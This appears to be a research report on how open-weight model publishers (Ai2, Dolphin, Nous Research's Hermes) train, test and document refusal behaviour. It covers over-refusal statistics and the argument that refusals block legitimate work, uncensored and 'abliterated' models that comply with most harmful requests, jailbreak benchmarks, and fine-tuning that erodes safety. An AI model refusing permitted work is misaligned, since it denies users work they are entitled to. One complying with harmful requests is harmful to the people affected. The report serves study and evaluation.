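| MATH (competition mathematics) | 31.5 | 32.6 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 86.2 | 84.5 |
| IFEval (obeying explicit instructions) | 72.8 | 71.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 12.4 | 12.4 |
| Average of all 11 scores other than safety | 57.1 | 56.5 |

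The Tülu 3 paper concluded that safety was "generally orthogonal" to the other skills, with no trade-off between them. The model trained with safety data had a small advantage, but this shouldn't be read as a benefit of that data, because there was only one run of each kind and individual scores moved by up to about two points in both directions. The run without safety data also had about 111,000 fewer examples, so the comparison shows the effect of adding refusals to a dataset. Replacing mathematics problems with refusals might well reduce a model's mathematics ability.

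Ai2 included safety as one of the 12 scores in its own average. Dropping the safety data lowered that average from 60.1 to 58.0, so the team had a reason to keep the data. Developers had no such incentive from the Open LLM Leaderboard.

Two experiments for Olmo 3 had more mixed results. Ettinger and colleagues started with 100,000 general examples and added up to 100,000 from one category at a time. For Think, adding safety data raised the average of nine general benchmarks from 39.2 to 40.9. Nearly all of the gain came from AlpacaEval, which rose from 19.0 to 33.0, probably because the starting mix was all reasoning problems, while the safety data included ordinary conversation.

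For Instruct, adding safety data lowered the average from 29.0 to 27.0, the worst result of the eight categories tried. HumanEval fell from 23.2 to 14.0 and IFEval from 61.7 to 56.0. This is the strongest sign in Ai2's work that safety data reduces performance, but safety examples made up as much as half of that mix, compared with 5% of the final one. Other additions lowered scores by similar amounts. Instruction-following data cut HumanEval to 14.6, and mathematics data cut IFEval to 54.0. Much of the loss probably occurred because the safety data displaced other training data, as any addition would.

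Other groups have found that safety data weakens a model's other abilities in some settings. Mixing in safety examples slightly lowered a chat score in one of Hsiung and colleagues' experiments, and training on refusals written by people made the Index SLM model lose other skills. The size of the loss seems to depend on how much safety data a publisher adds and who wrote the answers, and at the proportions Ai2 chose it is too small to see.

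### Safety after the later stages

Ai2's models lost some safety after supervised training. The two projects used different settings, so the scores are best compared within each row.

| Safety score | Supervised | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |
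| Olmo 3 7B Think | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 |

The preference labels probably contributed to Tülu 3's drop in safety scores. GPT-4o rated the answers on the same four axes as UltraFeedback, so even the labels for safety prompts gave harmlessness no separate weight. The last stage rewarded only correct mathematics and following checkable instructions. Over the preference and final stages, the 8B model's other scores rose by more than five points on average. This trade-off comes from later training aimed at other goals, so the ablation of safety data can't reveal it.

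Most of the loss was on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a model out of refusing. The 8B model's score fell from 88.3 to 62.0 on Do-Anything-Now, a set of 300 jailbreaks, but only from 98.4 to 94.7 on HarmBench, whose 321 harmful requests have no such tricks. Its XSTest score improved slightly.

In most of Olmo 3's preference pairs, by contrast, a large Qwen model wrote the chosen answer and a very small one wrote the rejected answer. A refusal in these pairs is therefore marked as chosen or rejected depending on which model wrote it.

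The Think models were trained on the same three datasets as the Instruct models, in nearly the same proportion, but scored more than 20 points lower on safety after supervised training. One difference is that DeepSeek R1 wrote the reasoning and answers for Think's safety prompts. At that stage, Olmo 3 32B Think scored 64.8 on safety, close to the 63.6 of a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. Think may have copied R1's lenient answers. If so, a publisher who downloads good safety prompts also has to check the answers.

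Longer reinforcement learning then raised the 32B Think model's safety score from 68.8 to 83.6 in Olmo 3.1. VentureBeat reported that Ai2 trained the model for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. The gain is surprising because the training data for this stage had no safety category, and Lu and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning on arithmetic reduced refusals. Some of the chat prompts came from Tülu 3's supervised mix, which includes safety prompts, so a few of those may have been included, though this is a guess. Ettinger and colleagues list gains in mathematics, reasoning and instruction-following but don't discuss the safety gain.

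### How Ai2 reports safety

*Tülu 3* gives a safety score for every model and training stage, with a breakdown by test for the 8B and 70B models. The score is the plain average of six tests:

- HarmBench, Do-Anything-Now and XSTest, described above;
- JailbreakTrigger, with 400 prompts that use 13 kinds of jailbreak;
- WildJailbreakTest, with 2,000 harmful adversarial prompts and 210 harmless ones;
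- WildGuardTest, with 1,725 items, a little under half of them adversarial.

A classifier called WildGuard decides whether each answer is a refusal.

This is far more than the Zephyr card offered, and it lets readers compare models. Tülu 3 8B scored 85.5, against 75.2 for Meta's own Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. But the average can mislead, because only XSTest and WildJailbreakTest give credit for answering harmless prompts. A program that refused everything would get full marks on the other four tests and 44% on XSTest, for an average of at least 74, about the same as Meta's model. Readers need the XSTest result beside the average to rule out a score earned by refusing everything.

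*Olmo 3* includes a safety row in its full results for Think and Instruct but omits it from the summary table near the front, which presents the flagship Think model.

### What a small publisher could copy

The supervised safety data is the easiest part to copy, since Ai2 has released the full Tülu 3 mix with its answers. Lambert and colleagues trained the 8B model on 32 GPUs for six hours, or 192 GPU-hours. If every example took equal time, the 110,983 safety examples accounted for about 23 of those GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, the price Ettinger and colleagues use for their own costs, that is about $45.

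A hobbyist would need much less. The table shows what it would take to add safety data to 100,000 helpfulness examples, or to the roughly 64,000 preference pairs in UltraFeedback, for a model of the same size.

| Addition | Safety examples | Extra GPU-hours | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, at Olmo 3 Instruct's share (5%) | about 5,400 | 1.1 | $2 |
| Supervised, at Tülu 3's share (12%) | about 13,400 | 2.7 | $5 |
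| Preference, at Olmo 3 Instruct's share (10%) | about 7,300 | 2.2 | $4 |

These are rough estimates from Tülu 3's training times. They assume that the publisher trains all the weights as efficiently as Ai2 and already has suitable hardware. Ai2's ablation compared all the safety data with none, so it doesn't show how well a few thousand examples would work. A publisher should sample from the harmless prompts as well as the harmful ones, and read some of the preference pairs before using them, given how Ai2 labeled them.

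Testing also takes little effort. A publisher could measure harmful compliance with HarmBench's 321 requests and over-refusal with XSTest's 450 prompts, and Ai2's evaluation software is public. Running the tests after each training stage would catch the kind of decline that Tülu 3 shows.

### How far the evidence reaches

Ai2 has more resources than a typical publisher. Ai2 (2025) reports that the US National Science Foundation and NVIDIA awarded $152 million to a project led by one of its researchers. Ettinger and colleagues put the computing cost of Olmo 3 32B Think at $2.75 million, and evaluation took 10% to 20% of the computing budget while they developed the 7B recipe. The work also took a lot of coordination. In Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, a former leader of the effort recalls sending 40% more Slack messages than anyone else at the institute to finish Tülu 3 and Olmo 2. A small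 publisher can copy the resulting data mix for a few dollars but can't afford dozens of trial runs to adjust it for a different model.

Ai2 also chose its own tests. WildGuardTest and WildJailbreakTest come from the same projects as two of the training datasets, and the judge comes from the WildGuard project. The team removed training prompts that overlapped heavily with the tests, but the remaining prompts were still similar in style. For most other skills, it held back a second set of benchmarks that it did not look at during development, but it had no such set for safety. The 18-point gain may therefore partly reflect training on prompts similar to the tests.

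Ai2's later training weakened Tülu 3's resistance to jailbreaks, and fine-tuning by others could do the same. Lambert and colleagues tested one example from another publisher, a Nemotron model fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. It scored slightly higher than the Llama model on HarmBench (84.4 against 80.6) but much lower on Do-Anything-Now (36.3 against 80.0). Thorough initial safety training may not prevent this, since it did not protect Guo and colleagues' Llama model from fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples.

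## Dolphin and Hermes: fine-tunes that advertise fewer refusals

Ai2 trains its models to refuse and publishes a safety score. Two other well-known publishers, the developer Eric Hartford (Dolphin series) and the company Nous Research (Hermes series), present a low refusal rate as a reason to choose their models. Both argue that the person who runs a model should decide what it refuses.

Dolphin and Hermes models are popular. Hugging Face counted 196,347 downloads of Hermes 4 14B in a month, and 92,782 of the eight-billion-parameter Dolphin 3.0. The listed parent of each is a base model, so their makers probably left refusals out of the training rather than removing them from a finished assistant.

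### Hartford's case for uncensored models

In his 2023 essay *Uncensored Models*, Hartford observed that many open fine-tunes had learned to refuse requests because their makers trained them on ChatGPT's answers. He thought this was fine for general purposes and "unarguably a good thing" for popular public chatbots, but he gave four reasons for also publishing models without refusals.

Hartford argues that people in different countries, parties and religions want different things from a model, and he thought ChatGPT reflected American popular culture and progressive politics. He also argues that refusals block legitimate uses, such as writing a novel with a murderer in it, erotic role-play, or satisfying curiosity about how a bomb works. He believes a model on his own computer should do what he wants, as his toaster and car do. Finally, he says people who want to give a model their own values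 need to start with one that doesn't already have someone else's, which he calls "composable alignment".

The novel is the most convincing example, because over-refusal hinders the writer's work. The toaster comparison works for requests that affect only the owner, but not when an answer could help someone hurt others. Hartford responds that users are responsible for what they do with a model, as they are with a knife or a lighter, but this only settles who is to blame afterwards and does not make the harm less likely.

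Hartford wanted to remove biased answers along with refusals. A commenter under the essay asked how he would recognize bias, and whether he would just be adding his own. Hartford later asked GPT-4 for a rebuttal and published it as *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*. He remarked that both sides had some validity but that his own argument was "of course, correct".

### How the Dolphin cards changed

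The original Dolphin dataset had about 4.5 million examples with answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Hartford announced that his team had filtered out "alignment, refusal, avoidance, and bias", so that users could add a "personalized alignment LoRA", meaning an adapter trained on their own values. The card for the first model, *Dolphin*, warned that the model would comply with any request, "even unethical ones", and advised readers to add their own alignment layer before offering it as a service. The cards for dphn's *dolphin 2.2 70b* and Hartford's *Dolphin 2.9 Llama 3 8b* have nearly the same warning and advice.

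Both are missing from Cognitive Computations' *Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.1 8B*. (Cognitive Computations, Hartford's group, is now called Quixi AI, and its Hugging Face page directs Dolphin users to the dphn account.) The newer card tells readers "You decide the alignment" and explains that they do this through the system prompt. The word "uncensored" appears only in the URL of a link to Hartford's essay. The "Evals" section says "TBD", although the card also lists six results from the Open LLM Leaderboard.

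The Dolphin 3.0 model card lists Ai2's Tülu 3 supervised mix, which includes safety data, as a source of training data. Cognitive Computations filtered its datasets with another group's reward model but doesn't report whether this removed the safety examples. Readers therefore can't tell from the card whether Dolphin 3.0 refuses more often than its reputation suggests.

A more recent card, for dphn's *Venice Role Play Uncensored*, describes a joint project with the chat service Venice.ai to create "the most uncensored version of Mistral 24B". It has no advice about an alignment layer either.

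### Hermes and user control

Nous Research describes its mission as advancing "human rights and freedoms" through open models and supporting their "unrestricted availability and use". In *Freedom at the Frontier*, the company complained that many models refuse simple questions and impose an authority's morality. It called its own Hermes 3 "unlocked, uncensored and highly steerable". A steerable model readily changes its behavior to follow the system prompt.

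Hermes 4 followed in August 2025. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) calls the model "neutrally-aligned" and contrasts it with models that show "policy rigidity", its term for putting the developer's rules first even when a prompt is plainly fictional. In the report's role-play trials, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 frequently added disclaimers about being an AI, while Hermes 4 tended to stay in character. The report illustrates this difference with sample outputs but gives no counts.

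If users are to control what Hermes refuses, a school should be able to make it stricter as easily as a novelist makes it more permissive. Teknium and colleagues showed that a system prompt could make Hermes less sycophantic and that the model readily adopted personas. Neither result shows that a system prompt can make it reliably refuse dangerous requests.

The latest Hermes language model on Nous Research's release list in October 2026 was Hermes 4.3, which has 36 billion parameters. *Introducing Hermes 4.3* recommends it for home computers and for companies that host their own models.

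Nous Research's *Introducing Arete-27B* (November 2026) describes a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B trained to "reinforce Western values". Nous had found that the original model refused or deflected politically sensitive questions, or answered them with the Chinese government's framing. On 803 prompts, the share of answers that adopted the Chinese state's account fell from 22% for Qwen to 0.9% for Arete. Arete is closer to Hartford's idea that every group deserves its own model than to the neutrality Nous claims for Hermes. The test doesn't cover dangerous requests, but it compares the fine-tune with its parent on the same prompts, so readers can see what training changed.

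### RefusalBench

Nous uses its own benchmark, RefusalBench, to measure how readily Hermes answers requests. Teknium and colleagues identified 32 categories of requests that leading models typically refuse and wrote 166 prompts to cover them. Claude Sonnet 4 classifies whether each reply is a refusal. The published scores are averages of five runs, and a higher score generally means fewer refusals.

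Three categories are scored in reverse, so a model earns credit for refusing: harm to minors, exploitation and human trafficking, and suicide and self-harm. The report does not name the other 29 categories.

| Model | RefusalBench score |
|---|---|
| Hermes 4.3 36B | 72.3 with reasoning, 74.6 without |
| Hermes 4 14B | 74.3 with reasoning, 39.9 without |
| Hermes 4 70B | 59.5 with reasoning, 49.0 without |
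| Hermes 4 405B | 57.1 with reasoning, 43.2 without |
| Grok 4 | 51.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 42.2 with reasoning, 23.4 without |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.7 |
| GPT-4o | 17.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 15.4 |
| GPT-5 | 11.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.8 |

The two 14B rows are the most useful comparison because Nous and Alibaba built their assistants on the same base model. Nous's assistant scored 32 points higher than Alibaba's with reasoning and about 17 points higher without it.

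RefusalBench gives the same credit for answering dangerous requests as for answering awkward ones, so its scores, like UGI scores, are not harmful compliance rates. It also does not check whether the answer is correct, which the UGI leaderboard does.

The reversed categories make the score even harder to interpret. If the prompts were spread evenly across categories, those three would contain about 16 of the 166. Hermes 4 405B's score of 57.1 could then mean that it refused all 16 and answered 53% of the rest, or that it refused none of the 16 and answered 63% of the rest. Readers therefore can't tell from the score whether the model refuses requests about harming children.

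A model that refused everything would score about 9 on the same assumption, yet gpt-oss-20b scored below 5. The reversed categories may be smaller than average, or the judge may not have counted some good replies, such as comforting a suicidal user and suggesting a helpline, as refusals. Nous has published the models' test responses, so an outsider could calculate separate results for the three categories, which would clear this up.

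The model card for Hermes 4.3 adds two errors, judging by a copy that the user genevaquant uploaded as *Hermes 4.3 36B*. The card labels the scores "% of Questions Answered", which is wrong for the categories where refusing earns credit. It also gives Nous's previous best score as 59.5, although the technical report lists 74.3 for Hermes 4 14B. Hermes 4.3's lead over 74.3 is equivalent to about half a prompt.

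At least two other benchmarks have the same name. *RefusalBench* (2025) tests models that answer from supplied documents. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, test refusals in biological research, and their results support part of Nous's complaint. According to appliedscientific's *RefusalBench*, the results page for that test, nine models refused at least 95% of clearly dangerous prompts, but their refusals of harmless ones ranged from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6. The page ranks models by this difference:

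J = share of dangerous prompts refused − share of harmless prompts refused

Grok's J is at least 0.92 and Kimi's is at most 0.09. Answering dangerous prompts lowers J, but it usually raises a model's score on Nous's benchmark.

### What the cards disclose

| | Dolphin 2.2 70B | Dolphin 3.0 8B | Venice Role Play Uncensored | Hermes 4 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it refuse less? | Yes, in plain words | Implied | Yes, in the name | Yes, as a selling point |
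| By how much? | No figure | No figure | No figure | Claims a record and refers to the report for full results |
| What did the publisher test? | General benchmarks | General benchmarks | No results given | General benchmarks and RefusalBench |
| Who should not use it? | Nobody named, but services should add an alignment layer | Nobody named | Nobody named | Nobody named |
| Who is responsible? | The user | The user | Not stated | Not stated |

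Dolphin 2.2 has the clearest warning, and Hermes 4 has been measured the most extensively. Nous Research's *Hermes 4 14B* presents the low refusal rate only as a benefit, using the phrase "without censorship", and has no section on risks. None of the four model cards gives a harmful compliance rate, so a company choosing between these models couldn't tell from them how much filtering each would need.

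### Should the deployer supply the safety layer?

Hartford's early model cards imply that the publisher supplies a compliant model and leaves whoever deploys it to add the safeguards. Nous's emphasis on user control leads to much the same arrangement.

This works best for a business with its own filters. A publisher of crime fiction, for example, knows its customers and what they write. It can run a classifier such as Llama Guard on requests and replies, and suspend users who abuse the service. Starting from a compliant model also has a technical advantage, because a filter can block an answer but can't recover one the model refused to write.

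Even with a filter, training the model itself to refuse helps. Suppose the filter misses one harmful answer in ten. If the model answers 65% of harmful requests, users get a harmful answer to 6.5% of them, compared with 0.3% if the model answers only 3%. The real difference may be smaller, because a request that gets past the model's refusals may be more likely to get past the filter too.

The kind of safety layer also matters. Hartford originally suggested an adapter, while the Dolphin 3.0 card relies on the system prompt. A prompt is much easier to add than an adapter but may be weak, since a short safety instruction only halved Zephyr's unsafe answers. A deployer could train a stronger layer on Ai2's public safety data, then test it on harmful and harmless requests.

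The division of labor fails when someone runs the model at home, because the user is also the deployer. Somebody who wants to cause harm won't install a filter against themselves. Refusals in the weights are a limited obstacle to that person, who can download a different model. They do more for people who mean no harm. The essay *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones* argues that the main strength of training with human feedback is preventing accidental harm to everyday users. For example, a person in crisis who asks a locally run model about suicide methods has no separate deployer to step in.

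Nous partly concedes this, since its own benchmark gives models credit for refusing in three categories. That implies a model should refuse some requests no matter who is running it. Nous and Ai2 then disagree about which requests those are, and Nous could make its position much clearer by publishing its scores for the three categories.

The other failure is an app that adds no safeguards of its own. Its users may not know which model they are talking to and probably never see the model card. The publisher can't check whether a developer followed its advice on safeguards, and Dolphin's current cards no longer give any. Dolphin 2.2, whose card still does, had 99 downloads in a month.

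There is little public evidence of what deployers do. The best example is Venice.ai, which, according to dphn, made the role-play model the default for all its users. The model card mentions no filter, though Venice may have one. Venice helped commission the low refusal rate, so it seems unlikely to have added a layer that restores most of the refusals.

Replicate passed on Hugging Face's warning about Zephyr, but if it applied a filter, the filter did not stop the unsafe answers that Vidgen and colleagues received through its service. Replicate may reasonably have expected its customers, who are mostly developers, to add their own filters. Each company in such a chain can assume that the next one will handle safety.

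Both publishers also deploy their models. Nous offers Hermes through Nous Chat, and dphn's model card links to a web chat and a Telegram bot. Neither publisher's card describes safeguards on these services. An outside tester could measure how much safety a publisher had added to its chat service by sending the same harmful requests to the service and to the downloaded weights, then comparing the compliance rates.

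## Surveys of model cards and tests of published fine-tunes

None of the Dolphin, Venice and Hermes cards reports how often the model complies with harmful requests, and surveys of Hugging Face suggest that this is normal. Cards for the most popular models usually mention safety, but cards for ordinary fine-tunes rarely do. In a small sample of fine-tunes that researchers tested in 2026, a safety note on the card was a poor predictor of the model's behavior.

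### Cards for the 500 most-downloaded models

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 open-weight models with the most downloads on Hugging Face on January 11, 2026. All but two had a model card (99.6%), and 376 (75.2%) had fields specifically about safety. Most stated a license, but only about a fifth mentioned an acceptable use policy.

Chae and colleagues searched the model cards for keywords based on a list of generative AI risks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They found terms related to information security for 288 models, to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons for 256, and to bias for 183.

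A card can match a keyword search without reporting any test. The search would match a card that warns a model might help with weapons, a card that reports the model refused 97 of 100 questions about them, and a card that advertises the model's willingness to answer. Some matches may also come from unrelated uses of words like "chemical", since it would be surprising if half of all popular cards discussed weapons of mass destruction. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often rely on general disclaimers and don't explain how the developer tested the model or where it failed. Zephyr's warning about "problematic text" is one such disclaimer.

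The number of keywords depended mostly on who had published the model. Cards from Meta and Google had many, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models had few. Download numbers explained less than 1% of the variation in keyword counts (R² < 0.01). A sparse card doesn't imply weak safety training, since Qwen-2.5-7B answered almost no harmful requests in the 21-model test described earlier.

The survey provides little evidence about hobbyists' fine-tunes, because most of the 500 models are large developers' own releases. Qwen models alone account for 96. The publisher of a typical fine-tune has no safety team and far fewer readers, so the model card is likely to be less detailed.

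An older and much larger survey, *What's documented in AI?* (2024), by researchers at Stanford University and Hugging Face, analyzed 32,111 model cards. Most models with substantial downloads had a card, but some cards were much more informative than others. The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had sparse cards or none, and found that adding them correlated moderately with higher weekly downloads. A publisher might therefore gain users by documenting a model well, but Chae and colleagues' results give no sign that safety information in particular attracts them.

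### Cards for everything else

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) examined the 97,940 models on Hugging Face, out of 2.9 million, that had more than 100 downloads. The team used a tool from the OWASP GenAI Security Project to turn each repository's card and metadata into a standard record of what the model is made of, then checked which fields the tool had filled. It filled the safety-risk field for 9,555 models (9.76%) and the limitations field for about 17%.

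The difference in popularity between the two samples must explain part of the gap between 75% and 10%, but the methods also differ. A tool that looks for structured fields can miss a warning in ordinary prose that a keyword search would find. The larger sample also includes image and speech models, many of which receive no requests they would need to refuse. The share of language models whose cards discuss safety is probably between the two figures.

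*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) scored 100 Hugging Face model cards and found that over 90% covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, while roughly 60% covered uses the model was not meant for.

The best figures on fine-tunes specifically come from Han and Takahashi's *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026). In January 2026 they ranked recent models with one to two billion parameters by number of derivatives, took the four with the most fine-tunes, and collected 2,688 fine-tunes and adapters made from them. They filtered the model cards by keyword, which left 1,298, and used a language model to check whether each card documented the task, the training method, the dataset, and any safety-related intent or measures. They then repeated the process for two larger parent models.

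| Parent model | Derivatives collected | Cards that document safety | Share of derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1,253 | 60 | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 562 | 41 | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 549 | 10 | 1.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 324 | 36 | 11.1% |
| **All four small parents** | **2,688** | **147** | **5.5%** |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,353 | 324 | 9.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 132 | 12 | 9.1% |

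The shares are correct only if none of the cards removed by the filter documented safety, which seems likely because the filter's keywords included "safety", "alignment" and "refusal". Among derivatives of the small parents, 1,067 cards documented the task and 1,060 the method, about seven times as many as documented safety. Only 65 cards did all four.

The 5.5% figure overstates how many publishers described a safeguard, because cards that announce the removal of refusals also count under the safety question as stating a safety-related intent.

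### Do the notes match the tests?

Han and Takahashi then compared some of these models with their parent models, using the instruct version of Llama-3.2-1B and the official release of Qwen3-1.7B. They deliberately chose a mix of fine-tunes with and without safety notes. They were mainly testing a repair method, but they also published each model's scores before repair.

The safety score is 100 minus the percentage of attempts that succeeded, averaged over five benchmarks of harmful requests, jailbreaks and similar attacks. A second score is the percentage of harmless requests the model answered, averaged over three tests of over-refusal. Three language models judged each answer, and the majority label counted. For the 11 small fine-tunes, the table shows the notes on the model cards alongside the change in each score, in percentage points.

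| Fine-tune | Safety note on the card | Change in safety score | Change in harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC (tool use) | Yes: refusal penalties | +18.5 | −29.7 |
| DynaGuard-1.7B (guardrail) | Yes: names safety datasets | +0.5 | −23.0 |
| APIGen-FC-v0.1 (tool use) | Yes: documented safety | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| Abliterated-Llama-3.2-1B | Yes: refusals removed | −1.9 | −2.0 |
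| CyberXP Agent (cybersecurity) | Yes: human oversight | −2.0 | +10.3 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO (conversation) | Yes: content safety | −14.2 | −0.8 |
| Vikhr-Instruct (instructions) | No | +6.2 | −0.5 |
| hh_harmful (harmful data) | No | −2.7 | −18.6 |
| code-instruct (code) | No | −3.1 | +12.6 |
| Instruct-v2-FC (tool use) | No | −5.7 | −1.7 |
| Sushi-Coder (code) | No | −13.5 | −9.0 |

Eight of the 11 fine-tunes scored lower on safety than their parents. The five without a note lost an average of 3.7 points. The six with a note lost nothing on average, but only because Qwen3-1.7B-FC's score rose; the other five also lost an average of 3.7 points. Qwen3-1.7B-FC seems to have scored higher than its parent largely because it refused more requests of every kind. It answered about 17% of the harmless requests, compared with 46% for its parent.

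Aegis-SFT-DPO is the case most likely to mislead readers. Its maker trained it on a content-safety dataset from NVIDIA and documented this on the card, yet it scored 14.2 points below Meta's instruct model, probably because the maker started from the base model. In the layer that Han and Takahashi measured, its weights differ from the instruct model's by 18.3%, exactly as much as the base model's do. If so, the safety data helped, since Aegis still scored about three points higher than the base model, but it helped much less than Meta's own training. A reader who saw "content safety" on the card could not have known that.

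Han and Takahashi call safety notes "a poor prior" and recommend testing a model before deciding whether to release it. Their results support this, but 11 models are too few to rule out a modest relationship between the notes and the scores, and the sample overrepresents well-documented models. The scores are also noisy. In a check of about 276,000 labels, all three judges agreed only 22% of the time, and some answers that the majority labeled as successful attacks began with an apology and a refusal.

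The tests may have missed some of the safety losses because every model received the same system prompt, which included an instruction to refuse unsafe requests. A much shorter instruction had halved Zephyr's unsafe answers, so the fine-tunes might give more unsafe answers in an app without such an instruction. The prompt could also help explain why the model with its refusals removed lost only 1.9 points, as could its parent's already low safety score of 55.8.

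Larger models showed no clearer pattern. On average, four fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.4 points higher on safety than their parent, and four fine-tunes of Qwen3.5-27B scored 2.3 points lower than theirs. Each group mixed very different models. The Llama group included a safety classifier, a coding model, an uncensored model and one trained on harmful data.

### Toxic language in popular community models

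In an earlier study, *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) also found that a fine-tune's stated purpose was a weak guide to its behavior. For each of six small instruct models from Google, Meta and Microsoft, they tested two of the most-downloaded community fine-tunes, excluding compressed copies. The models in the study had more than 60,000 downloads in the previous month.

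Each model received 2,400 prompts. Most came from a standard collection of text openings that can lead a model to write abusive language, and 400 concerned race, gender, age or religion. A classifier labeled the first 50 tokens of each reply as hateful or not. This differs from testing whether a model refuses harmful requests, because a model can give polite instructions for a crime or write abuse that nobody asked for.

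The uncensored version of Llama-2-7B produced toxic text for 10% of prompts, compared with 6.3% for its parent model. The version of Gemma-2-2B with its refusals removed did so for 0.8%, compared with 0.6% for its parent model. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that the publishers may have used different data, but the model cards didn't give enough detail to tell. Alternatively, removing refusals may make a model comply with more requests without making it more likely to insult people, and most of these prompts didn't ask for insults.

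Two versions of Llama-3.1-8B tuned for Chinese and German moved in opposite directions, but neither change was large enough to distinguish from chance.

Hawkins and colleagues found a clearer effect when they trained adapters on the harmless Dolly instructions. Toxicity rose by about 2.5 percentage points or more in five of the six models. Gemma-2B's rate rose from 1.1% to 8.8%, almost as high as the uncensored Llama's. A hobbyist who wanted a slightly better assistant could end up with a model about as toxic as one that was deliberately uncensored.

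### Testing models published as uncensored

Models whose names or cards advertise a lack of refusals comply with harmful requests much more often than other models. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched the names, tags and cards of models on Hugging Face for 18 terms, including "uncensored", "jailbreak" and "roleplay". The study excluded image generators and other unrelated types, which left 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts as of September 9, 2025.

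Running all of them was impractical, so Sokhansanj tested 20, along with five unmodified models for comparison. A script picked the 20, favoring large and recent models from different families. Each model received 50 prompts, drafted by DeepSeek R1 and revised by hand to avoid overlap with well-known tests. GPT-5 judged the answers. On 300 of them, it agreed with Sokhansanj 99.7% of the time about whether the model had complied.

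On average, the modified models complied fully or partly with 80.0% of the prompts, compared with 19.2% for the unmodified models. Size made no consistent difference. Some models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as others with 70 billion.

These averages combine very different requests. Some prompts break only Chinese rules, such as a request for a poem praising Taiwan's sovereignty, and many people would consider refusing them over-refusal. The results for plainly harmful instructions are more informative. Unmodified models complied with almost none of those, while modified models complied with more than 75%.

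Sokhansanj's 61-point gap is also not a before-and-after measurement, because the five unmodified models do not include the parents of all 20 modified ones. Some parents are already lenient. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, for example, complied with 39% of the prompts without having been uncensored.

In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) sampled 12 uncensored models made by each of four methods and compared each with its parent model by sending 55 harmful prompts to both. They counted a reply as compliance if it contained none of 227 common refusal phrases.

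| How the publisher made the model | Parent's compliance | New model's compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Training on uncensored data | 20.6% | 77.6% |
| Removing refusals by editing the weights | 12.5% | 68.0% |
| Merging existing models | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Compression | 71.9% | 68.1% |

The first two methods turned mostly cautious models into mostly compliant ones. Merging and compression usually started from models that already complied, and made little difference. That supports treating an untested compressed copy as about as safe or unsafe as its parent. The counting method is crude, however, because it would count a nonsense reply as compliance.

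### A few accounts supply most downloads

Sokhansanj found that five accounts received 60.6% of the tracked downloads and 20 accounts received 85.8%. The abstract gives the first figure for the top 5% of providers, but the results give it for five accounts. The most active account hosted 1,593 repositories, or 18.5% of the total.

Most of these accounts appear to belong to individuals or small teams, and several specialize in converting other people's models into formats that run on home computers. If these accounts documented safety consistently, a large share of downloaders would see the information. But someone who only converts a model may know nothing about how it lost its refusals beyond what is on the parent model's card.

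Download counts also overstate the number of users. Hugging Face counts a download each time somebody fetches the files, so one person who rents a new cloud machine every day can add hundreds a year. The whole collection had 43.1 million tracked downloads, slightly more than the 38.4 million for one ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

### How many uncensored models are there?

The number of fine-tuned models that drop or omit safety behavior depends heavily on the definition. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from May 2026, gives the most recent figure. Hugging Face then listed more than 6,000 "abliterated" models, up from about 600 in 2024. The label refers to one way of removing refusals by editing a finished model's weights, and the report attributes much of the growth to software that automates the method.

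| Date | Count | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 600 | Models labeled "abliterated" |
| July 2025 | 11,598 | Models that Lin and colleagues classified as uncensored from their ancestry and descriptions |
| September 2025 | 8,608 | Repositories matching any of Sokhansanj's 18 terms |
| May 2026 | over 6,000 | Models labeled "abliterated" |

Only the first and last rows use the same definition, so the table doesn't show a fall from 11,598 to 6,000. The growth in abliterated models may also partly reflect developers switching to abliteration from other methods. Lin and colleagues attributed 1,620 uncensored models to training and 548 to abliteration. By 2026, according to a US research consortium cited by Michigan Public, abliterated models outnumbered those made by all other methods.

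All the counts include duplicates. Of Lin and colleagues' models, 8,647 (about three-quarters) are compressed copies, and removing them leaves about 2,950. Sokhansanj's search could also match ordinary role-play models that are not uncensored.

Keyword counts also miss models whose publishers use other terms, such as "neutrally-aligned" for Hermes 4. Lin and colleagues tried to solve this by tracing ancestry. They built a network linking 17,104 models to their parent models and training datasets, then trained a classifier to spread known labels through it. For example, the classifier could label a model as uncensored if it had been trained on a dataset with the refusals deleted, even if the model card never mentioned the subject.

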